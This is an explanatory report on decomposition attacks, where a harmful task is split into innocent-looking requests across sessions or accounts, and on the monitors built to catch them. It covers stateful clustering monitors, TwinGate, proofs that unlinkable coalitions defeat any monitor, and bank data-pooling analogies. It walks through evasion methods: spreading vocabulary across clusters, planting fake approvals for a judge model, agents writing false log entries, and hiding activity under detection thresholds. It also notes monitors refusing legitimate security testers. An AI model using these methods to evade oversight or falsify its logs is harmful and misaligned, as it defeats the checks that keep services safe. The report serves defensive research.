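### Harm assembled from acceptable answers

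Early research on this problem looked at questions to a chatbot. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argued that a model can help someone swindle elderly people without answering a question about swindling, because the person can ask several questions that also have innocent uses and put the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues called this a *decomposition attack* and automated it, using a small model to send the questions to a larger one and combine its answers.

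Glukhov and colleagues measured the harm with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, comparing the small model's confidence in the right answer before (*p*) and after (*q*) the attack. The leakage is *q* ln(*q*/*p*), so a rise in confidence from 0.25 to 0.9 scores about 1.15. With one small model, decomposition scored 0.95 on the biology questions. A standard *jailbreak*, which tries to trick a model into answering a question it would normally refuse, scored 0.43. Decomposition also set off the safety filter less often, about 0.3 times per attack compared with 1.2 for the jailbreak. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defense that guarantees a limit on this leakage makes the model less useful to honest users.

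The harmful step can also happen outside the service. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tried to get models to write programs with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, succeeded only 2% of the time. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama added the hole, the success rate was 43%. Claude received only harmless requests, so checking each request separately, even perfectly, would not have revealed the misuse. The benefit was smaller for another weak model, Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help.

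### Keeping a history for each user

One defense is to judge a user's requests together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for such defenses in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They had a model rewrite existing questions about dangerous subjects to make them harder and more harmful. They kept only questions that Claude refused, that weak models got wrong, and that several strong models answered the same way without refusing. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

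GPT-5 got only 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. An attacker who split the questions into pieces got 51% right. The safety classifier Llama Guard ranked a random piece of a harmful question above a random piece of a permitted one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 76%. The permitted questions came from the same dataset of hazardous topics, so they were probably harder to tell apart from the harmful ones than ordinary traffic would be.

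Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then tried two ways of using a user's history. A *rolling window* shows the monitor the latest requests, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out by asking enough harmless questions. The other method keeps the user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are, and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the ranking rate rose from 71% for single requests to 86% for whole users, but harmless requests added as filler still caused many more false alarms.

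*Sequential monitors* do something similar within one conversation. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed one that tracks how a user's requests add up over a session, and published 4,641 tasks for testing such monitors. Sun, Li and colleagues tested a monitor of this type in *TwinGate* (2026), and it caught a fairly large share of attacks but flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. Their traffic mixed requests from many users, which was probably an unfair test of a monitor designed for single conversations.

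Newer sequential monitors record more and have more ways to respond. The one in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks what a user has already disclosed and whether the model's refusals are softening. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that can steer the model's answer or have it ask about the user's intentions, which inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal does. But an attacker can avoid any such monitor by opening a new conversation for each piece of the task.

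Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, measured how much this matters, using 26 attacks spread over many sessions. At first, a Claude model that judged one session at a time flagged all 26. Another model then reworded the suspicious sessions to look innocent. The table compares the single-session monitor with one that read every message in a case and one that read only 50 messages chosen by a ranking program.

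| What the monitor read | Attacks flagged before rewording | Attacks flagged after rewording | False alarms on 14 difficult harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Every message | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

A short, well-chosen history can apparently be more useful than a complete one, though the test was small and used only one family of models. Azarafrooz also gave each monitor the already collected sessions of one case, whereas a service with millions of accounts has to collect them itself.

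### How the stateful monitor works

The 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues collects related sessions by grouping them by content, whichever accounts they come from. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An *embedding* model converts the context into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
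3. The system compares this list with the center of each existing cluster of requests, which is roughly the average of the lists in that cluster. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious requests, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. The system adds up the cluster's highest scores. If the sum passes a threshold and enough of the scores are above a minimum, it calls a second language model. It also does this if the new request is very suspicious by itself.
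6. The second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious entries in the cluster, and allows or refuses it. Its instructions tell it to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

Suppose the system adds up the four highest scores and the threshold is 1.5. Someone asks an agent to check whether a password works, and the request scores 0.4. If the nearest cluster already contains requests with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the sum is 1.6, so the second model reads all four requests. If they all concern the same company's servers, the model may recognize an attack. As with the 36 colluding agents, scores too low to act on separately can together justify a closer look.

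This works only if the pieces of an attack resemble one another. Brown and colleagues expect that they usually will, because the pieces share subtle features that come from their common goal, even when the attacker disguises them.

Comparing requests with cluster centers keeps the monitor fast. Suppose a service has a million stored transcripts in 5,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every center takes 5 million multiplications, while comparing it with every transcript takes a billion. Comparing all the transcripts with one another to regroup them would take about 10¹⁵. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, groups past conversations in batches, but Brown and colleagues consider repeated regrouping too slow and compute-intensive for live traffic.

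The second language model is much slower than these comparisons, but the system rarely calls it, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than they would with the standard monitor alone. The savings would shrink if more varied traffic produced many more clusters.

### Results on simulated traffic

The test used the divided attack described at the start, with gpt-oss-120b as the orchestrator and GPT-5.2 as the sub-agents. The orchestrator could solve none of ten hard hacking exercises directly, but up to 40% of them through the sub-agents. The monitor had access only to the sub-agents' sessions.

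Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations taken from coding agents and web tasks. There were 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and in one case 27,200 harmless conversations for 272 harmful ones. They repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and the false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

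| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks than the standard monitor. When both caught 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor disturbed less than half as many harmless users. The standard monitor's results here are much better than the 20% recall mentioned at the start, which came from a separate test with different tasks.

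The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, the measured time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of this gain may come from catching more attacks rather than catching them sooner, because the measure counts a missed attack at its full length. An attacker may still be able to do serious damage in 25 steps.

Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and better ways of scoring single sessions now exist. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it generates text. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The classifier slowed the service by only 0.6%. Such a classifier could supply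 better scores for the first step of the stateful monitor. But its training labels mark harmful requests and harmful help from the model, so it could still miss pieces that are harmless on their own.

### What a 1.47% false positive rate costs

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the service would refuse at least one request in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. If the same traffic also contained ten distributed attacks, then at the rates in the test the standard monitor would catch five or six of them and the stateful monitor six or seven. With either monitor, more than 2,000 harmless conversations would include a refusal for each attack caught.

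Refusals of legitimate work would probably mostly affect professional security testers. The harmless traffic in the experiment was largely general coding and web work, so the results give little indication of how often the monitor would refuse these testers' requests. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their policy, which forbids the hacking exercises, can block legitimate defensive work.

Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because its rows for 10 and 100 times use different false positive rates. The advantage probably narrows because clusters fill up with harmless requests. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score above 0.5, and the system calls the second model when a cluster contains at least four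 such requests. The chance that harmless requests alone trigger this call is about 0.2% in a cluster of 50 and about 74% in a cluster of 500.

The service could then require more evidence before calling the second model, but it would miss small attacks. It could also narrow the clusters so that each collects fewer harmless requests, but narrower clusters would be more likely to split an attack between them.

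Sending suspicious cases to human analysts would spare honest users the refusals. At ten minutes each, reviewing 14,700 conversations would take 2,450 hours. If the conversations fell into clusters of 50 and an analyst could judge a whole cluster in half an hour, the work would take about 147 hours. Review also doesn't immediately show attackers which requests the monitor flags. Its main disadvantage is that an attack can continue until an analyst reaches it, so review is better suited to campaigns that last weeks than to those that last an hour.

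A service can also pause access while it investigates. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access to certain models when signals of suspicious activity pass a threshold, and then review the activity. The pause delays honest customers, but it also prevents an attacker from finishing an attack during the review.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

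Six testers attacked successive versions of the stateful monitor for two months. They could inspect its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that varying the vocabulary of an attack could spread it over neighboring clusters, which delayed the second model's review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters for too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues had the monitor consider several related clusters for each request and pass on only the most suspicious entries.

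The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. Some testers tried to mislead the second model by planting fake approvals in the text it read. The monitor caught these attempts in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. Brown and colleagues conclude that attackers who work hard to disguise their tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

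### TwinGate

Sun, Li and colleagues' monitor, TwinGate, also searches earlier requests for related ones and uses no account information. Its definition of "related" is different. A general embedding model places requests on similar subjects close together, but the pieces of one plan may have different subjects. For example, a script that searches folders and a routine that encrypts files could both be parts of a ransomware program.

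Sun, Li and colleagues therefore trained a second embedding model on pieces of thousands of harmful goals. Training pulled the pieces of each goal together, along with a statement of the goal itself, and pushed harmless requests away. TwinGate uses both models:

1. If the general model finds that a request is nearly identical to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. This keeps popular harmless requests from counting as evidence against one another.
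2. Otherwise, TwinGate uses the trained model to look for an earlier request with a similar purpose, and blocks the new request if it finds one that is close enough.

TwinGate blocks a request after a single match, so it can act sooner than a monitor that waits for several suspicious requests. The first piece of a plan always gets through because there is nothing to match it with. In one test, TwinGate first blocked the attacker at piece 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

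TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful goals that weren't in its training data, while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That false alarm rate isn't directly comparable to the stateful monitor's 1.47%, which counts conversations rather than requests. At 0.2% per request, a conversation with ten requests has about a 2% chance of a false alarm if the errors are independent. TwinGate's test data also consists of short requests, while the stateful monitor's includes long sessions of agents using tools.

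Memory limits how much history TwinGate can keep. A single graphics processor can store about 6 million requests, or about an hour of traffic at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests per second. When the memory is full, TwinGate merges similar old requests. It still performed well when it had room for only a quarter of the traffic, even with the pieces of each attack spaced as far apart as possible. A service could add more processors, but an attacker willing to wait for weeks might still outlast the memory.

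*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, found much worse results for both designs. The study used 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do as a whole, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality that the attacks needed. Each monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Under those limits, TwinGate and a version of the stateful monitor let every attack succeed, and a version of the sequential monitor let 97.6% succeed. When TwinGate had to meet only the 1% limit, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

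The matched requests probably explain much of the difference. In the stateful monitor's own test, the attack pieces were at least faintly unusual compared with ordinary coding work. If honest customers ask for the same pieces, the content of a request gives almost no evidence of who will combine the answers. The comparison may understate how well the original stateful monitor works, because Sun, Zhao and colleagues adapted the monitors to read only requests, while the original also reads the agents' actions.

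### What AI companies have disclosed

AI companies have published much less about their own monitoring across accounts. After the distillation campaigns described earlier, Anthropic wrote that it had built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools that look for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It did not explain how these work, perhaps because the details would help attackers.

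People still seem to do much of the linking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a process that starts with leads from detection tools, staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is responsible, and ban the accounts involved. Anthropic's September 2026 report discusses several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that used different tools and seemed to be working separately. Anthropic concluded from their methods and objectives that they belonged to one operation. A program that grouped accounts by their software would probably have missed the connection. But criminals copy one another's methods, so the conclusion is less certain than one based on a shared payment card or stolen key.

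According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI similarly runs classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists over users' content and behavior, then assesses the accounts or conversations they flag. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes a newer system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns in related activity. OpenAI's existing safeguards for the customers it is meant for judge each request separately. The new system is meant to work even when customers keep their data on their own infrastructure, by returning limited safety signals without revealing prompts or answers. "Related activity" could mean several requests from one customer, so this isn't clear evidence that OpenAI compares different customers' accounts.

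Neither company appears to have published the recall or false positive rate of its cross-account monitoring. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these systems do better than the research monitors, or how many unrelated customers they link by mistake.

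## Limits when the participants coordinate to avoid detection

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun and colleagues found that monitors stopped almost none of their divided attacks. In the theoretical half of the study, they argue that better models would not be enough, because the service doesn't know who ends up with the answers and no model can supply that information.

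### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces, A, B and C, and a service receives a request for each from three accounts with no visible connection. One person might own all three accounts and combine the answers on a home computer, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each want one piece for a legitimate project. The requests, accounts and timing would be identical in either case.

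A rule that uses only these records must make the same decisions in both worlds. When the first request arrives, the rule has the same input in either world, so it makes the same decision, assuming that any random numbers it uses are also the same. The second request then arrives with the same history, and the same reasoning applies to it and to the third. If the rule allows all three requests, someone builds the harmful program in the first world but not in the second. If it blocks one, it stops an attack in the first world and refuses an honest customer in the second. Blocking every request would prevent every attack, but the service still couldn't tell which world it is in.

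The argument also applies to more capable monitors. Sun and colleagues prove that it covers anything the service calculates from the requests, including draft answers, the model's internal activity and the verdicts of other models, because all of these would also be identical. In the earlier example of two agents that each post a random-looking bit, a monitor could read the message by looking at both bits. Here the monitor already has everything that reached the service, and the participants pool the information somewhere else.

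A *linkable group* is a set of requests that a service can tell come from the same source. A *coalition* is a set of accounts or agents that pool their results, whether or not anyone can see that they do. The defender wants to judge coalitions but can observe only linkable groups. One coalition may use many linkable groups, and one group may contain many unrelated customers, as with the resellers in the distillation campaigns.

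### The price of stopping an attack

The argument leaves open how often each world occurs, so a defender might still do well on average. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate the best possible trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing honest customers. Their defender has the service's complete history, exact labels for the linkable groups, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplies. The main result also assumes that

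- the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and can't obtain it any other way,
- no two harmful tasks share a piece, and
- honest customers request the same pieces, and nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs.

Under these assumptions, the lowest attack success rate that the defender can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the expected number of harmless requests that the defender blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

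Suppose a task has three pieces, which 10, 20 and 50 honest customers also request, respectively. The defender has to withhold only one piece, so it should choose the first. Blocking that piece for everyone stops the attack and refuses 10 honest customers. Blocking it for everyone with a probability of 50% stops the attack half the time and refuses five honest customers on average. No rule can do better, because the attacker's request could equally well be any of the 11, so a rule that blocks it half the time also blocks each honest request half the time. *D* is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of honest customers who request the task's least requested piece.

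The study's simplest case has 91 tasks, which need 365 pieces in total, and one harmless request for each piece. To stop every task, the defender must block one harmless request per task, so *D* is 91, or 24.9% of the 365 harmless requests. If the service will refuse only 1% of them, *B* is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. Reducing attack success to 50% would require refusing about 12.5%.

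The figures are similar for the 11,393 harmless requests in the full dataset, where each piece has between 10 and 53. Stopping every attack would also block 17.5% of the harmless requests. If at most 1% of them may be blocked, about 94% of attacks still succeed.

These percentages cover only honest requests for the pieces that attackers need, and such requests may be a small part of all traffic. If they made up one in 1,000 harmless requests, refusing a quarter of them would affect 0.025% of harmless traffic. For a short list of very dangerous tasks, a service might reasonably accept that and refuse one piece of each task to everybody. However, the burden would fall entirely on people with a legitimate use for that piece, and a real service doesn't have a complete list of harmful tasks.

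### When honest users are recognizable

The defender can do much better if honest use has a pattern that attacks lack. Suppose a software company has used one account to request the same piece every week for a year, and the attacker's request comes from a new account. The service can allow the company's request and block the attacker's.

Sun and colleagues measured how much this helps by assigning the same 11,393 harmless requests to groups in different ways. When all the honest requests for a piece came from one stable group, the defender could stop every attack by refusing about 0.8% of the harmless requests, or one for each of the 91 tasks. When honest users also kept arriving in new groups, the defender had to refuse the full 17.5% to stop every attack. For random groupings between these extremes, when the defender could refuse at most 1% of harmless requests, the median attack success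 rate was 80%, with most results between 36% and 91%.

It isn't clear where real traffic falls in this range, because public datasets don't show which accounts belong together or who pools the answers. Many developers use one account for years, which favors the defender, but a popular service gains new honest customers every day. Repeated attempts remove the defender's advantage anyway, because at any low limit on refusals, attack success approaches 100% as attempts increase.

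### Perfect understanding of the requests

The study also tested monitors that never misunderstood a request. The table shows their results on the main test tasks when each attacker had one attempt per piece.

| What the monitor used | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The exact piece each request supplies, added up over the whole service | 0% | 22.3% |
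| The exact piece each request supplies, added up within each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| The exact piece, and who pools the answers | 0% | 0% |

Adding up over the whole service treats unrelated participants as one coalition, while adding up within each group misses a coalition spread across several groups. Only the monitor in the last row avoids both errors, but it needs information that a real service doesn't have.

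Across 1,381 settings, the median realistic monitor blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as harmless requests for the same pieces. Several monitors at first told the two kinds of request apart almost perfectly because the generated harmless requests all began with the same 162 characters, which the attack requests lacked. Once the researchers deleted this text, the monitors did about as well as guessing.

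The researchers rotated the attacker's role among equivalent requests, which guaranteed that nothing in a request revealed its purpose, so the experiment could hardly have come out differently on this point. The results show what follows if attack requests are indistinguishable from honest ones, but they don't test whether real attackers achieve this. The operators of GTG-1002 probably didn't, since they needed a cover story.

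Dividing a task can also fail even when no monitor is present. Sun and colleagues screened 491 programming tasks, all invented for the study, and the divided version produced a working program for only 262 of them. The success rates above exclude the other 229.

### Dishonest sensors

So far the records have been accurate, even if incomplete. Engineers have also studied sensor networks in which an adversary takes over some of the sensors and makes them send false reports. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) calculated how many of these *Byzantine* sensors an adversary needs to make the fusion center *blind*, meaning that it can do no better with the reports than by relying on the base rate alone.

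In their model, every sensor observes the same situation and reports yes or no. The most damaging dishonest sensors always report the opposite of what they observed. If a share *a* of the sensors does this, and each sensor has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, then the difference between the share of yeses when there is a plan and the share when there isn't is

(1 − 2*a*)(*r* − *f*).

Suppose *r* is 60% and *f* is 40%. If all the sensors are honest, the center receives 60% yeses when there is a plan and 40% when there isn't. If a quarter are dishonest, these rates become 55% and 45%, and the center needs about four times as many reports to be equally sure. If 45% are dishonest, the rates become 51% and 49%, and the center needs about 100 times as many reports as when all are honest. If half are dishonest, both rates are 50%, so additional reports are useless.

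The threshold of one half depends on what the dishonest sensors know. Kailkhura and colleagues assume that they know only their own observations, but members of a plan usually know that the plan exists. If dishonest sensors always reported the opposite of the truth, one sixth of the sensors would be enough in this example, because half of all reports would be yes whether or not there was a plan. If there was a plan, all the yeses would come from honest sensors. If there wasn't, yeses from honest sensors would make up 33% of all reports, and yeses from dishonest sensors would make up the other 17%.

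More detailed reports can raise the threshold. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, found that if each report takes one of *M* values, the adversary must control (*M* − 1)/*M* of the sensors, which is 75% for two-bit reports and 99.6% for eight-bit reports. But this assumes that the adversary knows neither the truth nor how the sensors turn observations into values. An agent that knows what a harmless score looks like can report one, so the extra protection probably doesn't work against it.

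The center can also try to identify dishonest sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes a method that counts how often each sensor disagrees with the center's overall decision. In the example, an honest sensor disagrees with a correct decision 40% of the time and a dishonest one 60%. After 100 correct decisions, the expected counts are 40 and 60, a gap of about four standard deviations. This works only if the center is usually right and the dishonest sensors misreport regularly. If a sensor reports honestly for months and misreports only on the day the plan is carried out, its expected count until then is the same as an honest sensor's.

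### Agents that write their own logs

An AI agent that writes its own log is reporting on its own behavior. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite, whereas operating systems can protect their logs from tampering.

Outside attackers can also feed false records to an honest agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks on agents that manage computer infrastructure. The attackers planted misleading entries in the agents' monitoring data, and the agents responded by compromising their own systems. Filtering the data blocked these attacks without harming normal performance.

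For agents' logs, the threshold of one half is too optimistic. Honest sensors can outvote dishonest ones because all the sensors observe the same thing, but each agent's log mostly describes a different step. Suppose that, among the three agents that leaked customer records, the formatting agent's log falsely lists a public price list as the source of its spreadsheet. The other two logs correctly show that the support agent read customer records and the partner agent uploaded the spreadsheet. Neither shows where the spreadsheet came from, so one false entry hides the link between the customer records and the upload, even though two of the three logs are accurate. Exposing the false entry requires an outside record of the same step, as with the false tool calls that METR found.

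*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents) responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organizations. This is sensible inside a company, but in the GTG-1002 campaign the attackers operated that layer.

### The square-root law

Participants who coordinate also face limits, especially if their plan requires a lot of activity. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) studied a sender who wants to transmit a message over a noisy radio channel without an eavesdropper noticing that anything was sent. They proved that the amount of information the sender can hide over *n* uses of the channel grows only in proportion to √*n*. As *n* grows, a sender who tries to exceed that limit will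 either almost certainly be detected or fail to communicate reliably.

A simplified version with scores shows why. Suppose a monitor adds up *n* independent observations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and hidden activity raises each one slightly. The noise in the total grows only with √*n*, as it did for the summed scores of the 36 colluding agents, so the participants must keep their total contribution below some fixed multiple of √*n* to stay hidden. The table is calculated for a contribution of half a standard deviation of the total, which a test with a 5% false positive rate detects about 13% of the time.

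| Observations | Hidden activity in total | Hidden activity per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.0005 |

A larger population can hide more activity in total, but the hidden activity has to be a smaller share of all activity. The monitor doesn't need to link accounts, because it adds up activity across all of them.

The same law applies to attackers who flood a website with traffic from hijacked home devices. In *Fundamental scaling laws of covert DDoS attacks*, Ramtin, Nain and colleagues (2021) modeled an internet provider that collects traffic counts from home routers in one place. They found that the traffic an attacker can send without detection grows with the square root of the number of hijacked homes, so 100 times as many homes allow only ten times as much hidden traffic. Data from thousands of real routers supported this.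 In *Are Covert DDoS Attacks Facing Multi-Feature Detectors Feasible?*, Ramtin, Towsley and colleagues found the same scaling for detectors that use several measurements of the traffic at once.

The law can substantially limit attacks that need volume, such as a flood of traffic or a distillation campaign with millions of exchanges. It does little against Sun and colleagues' attacks, which need about four requests each, too few to noticeably change any total on a service with millions of users.

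The law also depends on the monitor knowing exactly what normal activity looks like. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, note that it may not hold if the eavesdropper is uncertain about the noise. As with the total for 10,000 agents, a small error in the estimate of normal behavior can be as large as the hidden activity. If the estimate could be off by 0.001 per observation, the participants could hide 10,000 units of activity in ten million observations, compared with about 1,600 under the square-root law. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also notes that hidden messages can grow in proportion to *n* in some models, and recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt".

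### Waiting for an alarm

A company that monitors its agents continuously has to decide how often it will tolerate a false alarm. With the cumulative-sum detector from the password-guessing study, making false alarms rarer usually delays detection only a little, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If an attack shifts each observation by half a standard deviation, the standard formula gives a delay of roughly 74 observations with one false alarm per 10,000 observations, and 111 with one per million.

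*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that when the adversary knows the false-alarm limit and can adapt to it, the detection delay can grow in direct proportion to the time between false alarms. Making false alarms 100 times rarer could then make the delay 100 times as long.

An adversary has to act more weakly to stay hidden for longer, which limits the damage. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) finds that the total damage before detection is greatest when the strength of the activity is inversely proportional to the square root of the time between false alarms. If damage is strength multiplied by duration, a defender who makes false alarms 100 times rarer allows about ten times as much damage. The standard formula suggests a much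 smaller increase.

### More accounts, more possible links

Dividing a plan among more accounts also gives the defender more chances to connect them. Two hundred accounts form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of linking each pair, perhaps through a reused payment card or a timing mistake, it can expect to find about 20 links.

Twenty links, if they occur independently, would expose only about 36 of the 200 accounts, mostly in separate pairs. If the defender's chance of linking each pair rose to 1%, about 80% of the accounts would be connected in a single cluster.

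The defender also has to tell real links from false ones. A million honest accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even a false link rate of one in a billion produces about 500 false links. Looking for chains of three accounts helps a lot, because the coalition would contain about four such chains, while the honest accounts would produce an average of only 0.5. But this estimate assumes that false links are independent, and colleagues who share an office network can easily form long chains of them.

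The coalition's links may not be independent either. If all 200 accounts came through one reseller, the defender might find every link at once or none, even if the average is 20.

This effect helps the defender much less against small coalitions, which have few pairs to expose. Four accounts form only six pairs, so at the same 0.1% chance per pair the defender would find a link in about one case in 170. If the accounts are unlinkable, the chance per pair is zero, and the defender will find no links however many accounts there are. The defender then needs evidence from outside the requests, such as verified identities or records from the systems where people use the answers.

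## Shared records, verified identities and narrower permissions

An AI service can't tell one attacker with three accounts from three strangers if their requests look the same. It could get more evidence by comparing records with other organizations or verifying who is behind each account. A defender can also limit what each account or agent can do, which may stop a plan that nobody has recognized. Banks have tried pooling records and verifying identities to catch money launderers, so their experience is a good place to start.

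### Payments split across banks

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In *smurfing*, launderers try to avoid these reports by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, often made by several people at several banks.

Suppose ten people each deposit $9,000 in cash, two at each of five banks, and then transfer the money to one account at a sixth bank.

| Who is looking | What they can see |
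|---|---|
| Each of the first five banks | Two customers who deposit $9,000 and send it on |
| The sixth bank | $90,000 arriving from ten people |
| Someone with all the records | $90,000 in cash, deposited in amounts just below the threshold and collected in one account |

The sixth bank might assume that ten customers have paid a small builder. Pooling the banks' records reveals the scheme because every transfer names both accounts, so the records contain the whole chain. An AI service's logs contain no such link when one person uses two accounts and combines the answers outside the service. Pooling may therefore help AI companies less than it helps banks.

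### Project Aurora

In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, tested how much pooling records could help. Its researchers generated two months of artificial payments through 29 financial institutions among 155,250 people and companies in six countries. They hid smurfing schemes among these payments, along with longer chains of accounts that split money up and brought it back together.

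When each bank had only its own payment data, fixed rules of the kind many banks use found at most 25% of the launderers, while machine-learning models found more than twice as many. The best model, a neural network designed for graphs, found about 80% when given payments across all six countries. Compared with the rules at a single bank, most of the trained models also raised about 40% fewer false alarms with one bank's data and about 75% fewer with a whole country's.

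BIS reports detecting up to three times as many launderers and cutting false alarms by up to 80%. But that comparison is between simple rules at one bank and machine learning on pooled data, so much of the gain came from replacing the rules. Pooling itself seems to have raised the detection rate from roughly half to about 80%.

The researchers then repeated the test with privacy protections. They first tried *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but encrypting everything made the data too large to process. Instead, they encrypted names and account numbers and added random noise to the payment data. They also tried *federated learning*, in which banks train a shared model by exchanging model updates rather than payment data.

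| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| National pools | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One cross-border pool | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning without any pool | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

In the cross-border pool, privacy protections reduced detection by only about five percentage points. The last row is the most relevant to divided plans. With federated learning, each bank learned what launderers elsewhere looked like and found more of its own. But each bank could still search only its own payments, so it tended to miss the links between launderers. Sharing a better detector therefore doesn't replace sharing records when the evidence is in how the records connect.

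### Beyond the first synthetic test

Synthetic data can't show whether real launderers behave like the simulated ones. Aurora trained its models on labeled examples of the same kinds of scheme they later had to find, whereas real banks have labels only for launderers they have caught. Aurora also assumed that launderers' behavior would not change. No record in its data had a missing field, and no scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

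*Project Hertha*, a larger simulation by the BIS and the Bank of England, found smaller gains. It modeled 1.8 million accounts at eight banks in one country. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which could see transfers between all the banks but had less information about each customer, found 39%. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they found 12% more illicit accounts than they had alone, which would be about 49% of the total. The improvement was 26% for types of scheme that the models had not seen in training, and detection accuracy doubled for some complex schemes.

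Hertha's models flagged 1% of accounts, and about 1% of accounts were illicit. The models found 44% of the illicit accounts, so roughly 56% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. If only one account in 1,000 were illicit and the models still flagged 1%, they would flag ten times as many accounts as there were illicit ones, and at least 90% of the flags would be wrong.

BIS has since begun a second phase of Aurora to test these methods in practice. In July 2025, BIS was still collecting case studies for it.

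The UK has already tried pooling real data. In May 2024, seven banks began giving account data to a joint team at the National Crime Agency, which combined it with the agency's own records. By late July, the team had produced 90 intelligence packages and identified eight new criminal networks. The agency made the project permanent in 2025, after it had produced more than 300 intelligence products, according to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*. The project also helped police identify and arrest four suspects in an investigation of a suspected laundering group from the Western Balkans.

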